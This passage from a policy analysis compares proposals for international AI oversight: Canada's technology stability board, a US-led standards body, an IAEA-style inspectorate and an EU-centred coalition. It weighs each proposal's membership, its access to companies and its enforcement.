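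That is a much bigger job than the one done by the Financial Stability Board, Carney's model, which monitors a whole industry and makes recommendations to governments. Solomon's board would need testers, secure computers and access to unreleased models worth billions of dollars, or it would have to rely on national institutes to do the testing. The Canadian government hasn't publicly explained which approach it has in mind.

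On the same day, Canada and 19 other countries went further in a joint statement at the UN General Assembly. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and call governments together when models reached certain levels of capability. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey among the other 19. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index is based in Canada or these six countries.

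Trump also spoke to the Assembly that day and said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. When asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon talked about Canadian legislation and money for Yoshua Bengio's research.

The G7's digital ministers met online on October 20. The United States wouldn't back the high-level group that France wanted, so the meeting produced only a chair's statement. According to 春夏冬, the ministers discussed what developers could do to reduce risks at every stage, including before release, and the statement said G7 members needed a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

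The statement creates nothing new and mentions a high-level group only as an option members could consider. The group would connect four G7 working groups that already deal with parts of the problem, two on cybersecurity and digital policy and two that report to finance and foreign ministries. For the technical work, the statement refers to existing bodies and reports, including the institutes' network, the Hiroshima reports and industrial standards organisations. Developers would cooperate voluntarily.

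A group that coordinates G7 committees would do useful administrative work, since finance officials and cybersecurity agencies ought to talk to each other when a model finds flaws in banking software. But its role would be much more limited than that of a board that examines models.

As of December 3, the board was still a proposal. Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that the world needed "to set something up very quickly", days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. He said Canada was working with its allies but didn't say directly whether governments had agreed to set up the board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

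### Two rival designs

One rival is the US-led standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed at Évian. According to Semafor, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said after the lunch that he hoped common standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Under that arrangement, a country that adopted the standards could expect to keep using American AI, which is the most valuable benefit anyone has suggested offering members of such a body.

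The other model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's leaders suggested as a precedent in 2023. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the agency's inspectors check that they aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to build weapons. Inspectors count the material, install cameras and seals, and compare their findings with the government's records. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

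An AI inspectorate would send its staff to data centres and developers. The 20 countries at the UN called for an institution that can "enable verification", which would be a step towards an inspectorate, although they didn't ask for one by name.

| | Technology stability board | US-led standards body | IAEA-style inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the United States join? | Not under Trump, on present evidence | More likely, since it would be in charge, but it hasn't agreed | No; Trump has rejected international control |
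| Would China? | Perhaps, if membership followed the Financial Stability Board's | Almost certainly not | Doubtful, and only if American developers faced the same inspections |
| Can it see inside companies? | Only where a member's law or the company allows it | American companies, if Washington requires it and shares the results | Yes on paper; better at finding chips than judging models |
| Can it impose a cost? | Bad publicity, and whatever penalties members have at home | Yes, by withholding access to American models | Only if powerful governments back it |

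No design passes all four tests. They fail in different places, though, and each has a reasonable defence.

### The case against the Canadian board

The strongest objection to Carney's idea is that it could produce another set of recommendations. Governments already have general statements from four AI summits, and a board without legal powers might only publish more of them, more often. It would have the least influence over the United States, its most important member and the one most inclined to ignore it.

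Supporters of a standing body can answer that the Financial Stability Board has no legal powers either, yet large banks face similar rules in New York, London and Tokyo. A permanent staff can keep working on a standard between summits, whereas each AI summit has had a new host with new priorities. A board that discussed the Seoul summit's risk thresholds every month would have found it harder to abandon them.

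This reply is convincing on continuity but less so on compliance, because the financial rules followed a crisis that had cost governments enormous sums, and AI hasn't yet done comparable damage.

### The case against American leadership

The Hassabis plan is risky for allies because the US government, which would lead the body, could cut off their access, as it did in June. Members might spend years aligning their laws with American standards, and a president could then change those standards or ignore the promise of access.

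Smaller companies have a related worry. Aidan Gomez of Canada's Cohere warned in September against a few companies in Silicon Valley "setting the bar" and then making it harder for others to follow. He was criticising Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, not this plan, but a body that met in Washington and relied on the leading developers for expertise would be open to the same criticism.

The plan's defenders reply that allies already depend on American decisions, and that with a written agreement tying access to a known standard, allies would at least know what they had to do to keep that access.

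China would stay outside such a body. A common test would still protect users of American models, but it wouldn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that follow a few months behind.

### The case against inspectors

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails first because AI inspectors have nothing as informative to count. A bomb needs kilograms of rare material that can set off a detector. AI inspectors could count chips and data centres, but they would learn little from this about what a model can do.

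The comparison with the IAEA also fails on who would have to accept inspection. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their sites to open. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, the two governments that have the most to hide and are best able to refuse. If it followed the nuclear precedent exactly, it would mostly inspect countries such as Canada and Brazil and leave the most capable models, in California and Hangzhou, unexamined.

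Advocates accept much of this but point out that inspectors needn't examine everything. A limit on the size of training runs would be useful even if nobody could check for every hidden copy of a model, because very large data centres are hard to conceal and only a few companies can afford them. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than ten years before governments agreed on the treaty that gives it most of its powers. An AI agency could likewise start by developing equipment and training inspectors, so it would be ready if the two governments changed their minds.

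That is a case for research into verification, and a fairly strong one. It doesn't give anyone a reason to expect inspections soon.

### Starting without Washington

A board could also begin with willing governments and rely on the one member that has enforcement powers. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model and have it withdrawn from a market of 27 countries. If Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU agreed on common tests, and the AI Office used them in its own evaluations, an American developer that wanted to sell in Europe would have to take them seriously even if the United States had not joined.

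There is some interest in a standing body. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has said that Europe will work with Canada and others on evaluating models, early warnings and security. Most AI agreements have stayed weak because they needed the consent of the government most likely to object, which wouldn't have a vote in such a body.

The arrangement could have serious drawbacks. A developer might keep its best model out of Europe, or release it there months late. The US government could respond to a withdrawal order with tariffs or export controls. The AI Office would also need enough skilled testers, and permission to share confidential findings with governments outside the EU. The board might never review a model that a company used only inside its San Francisco offices.
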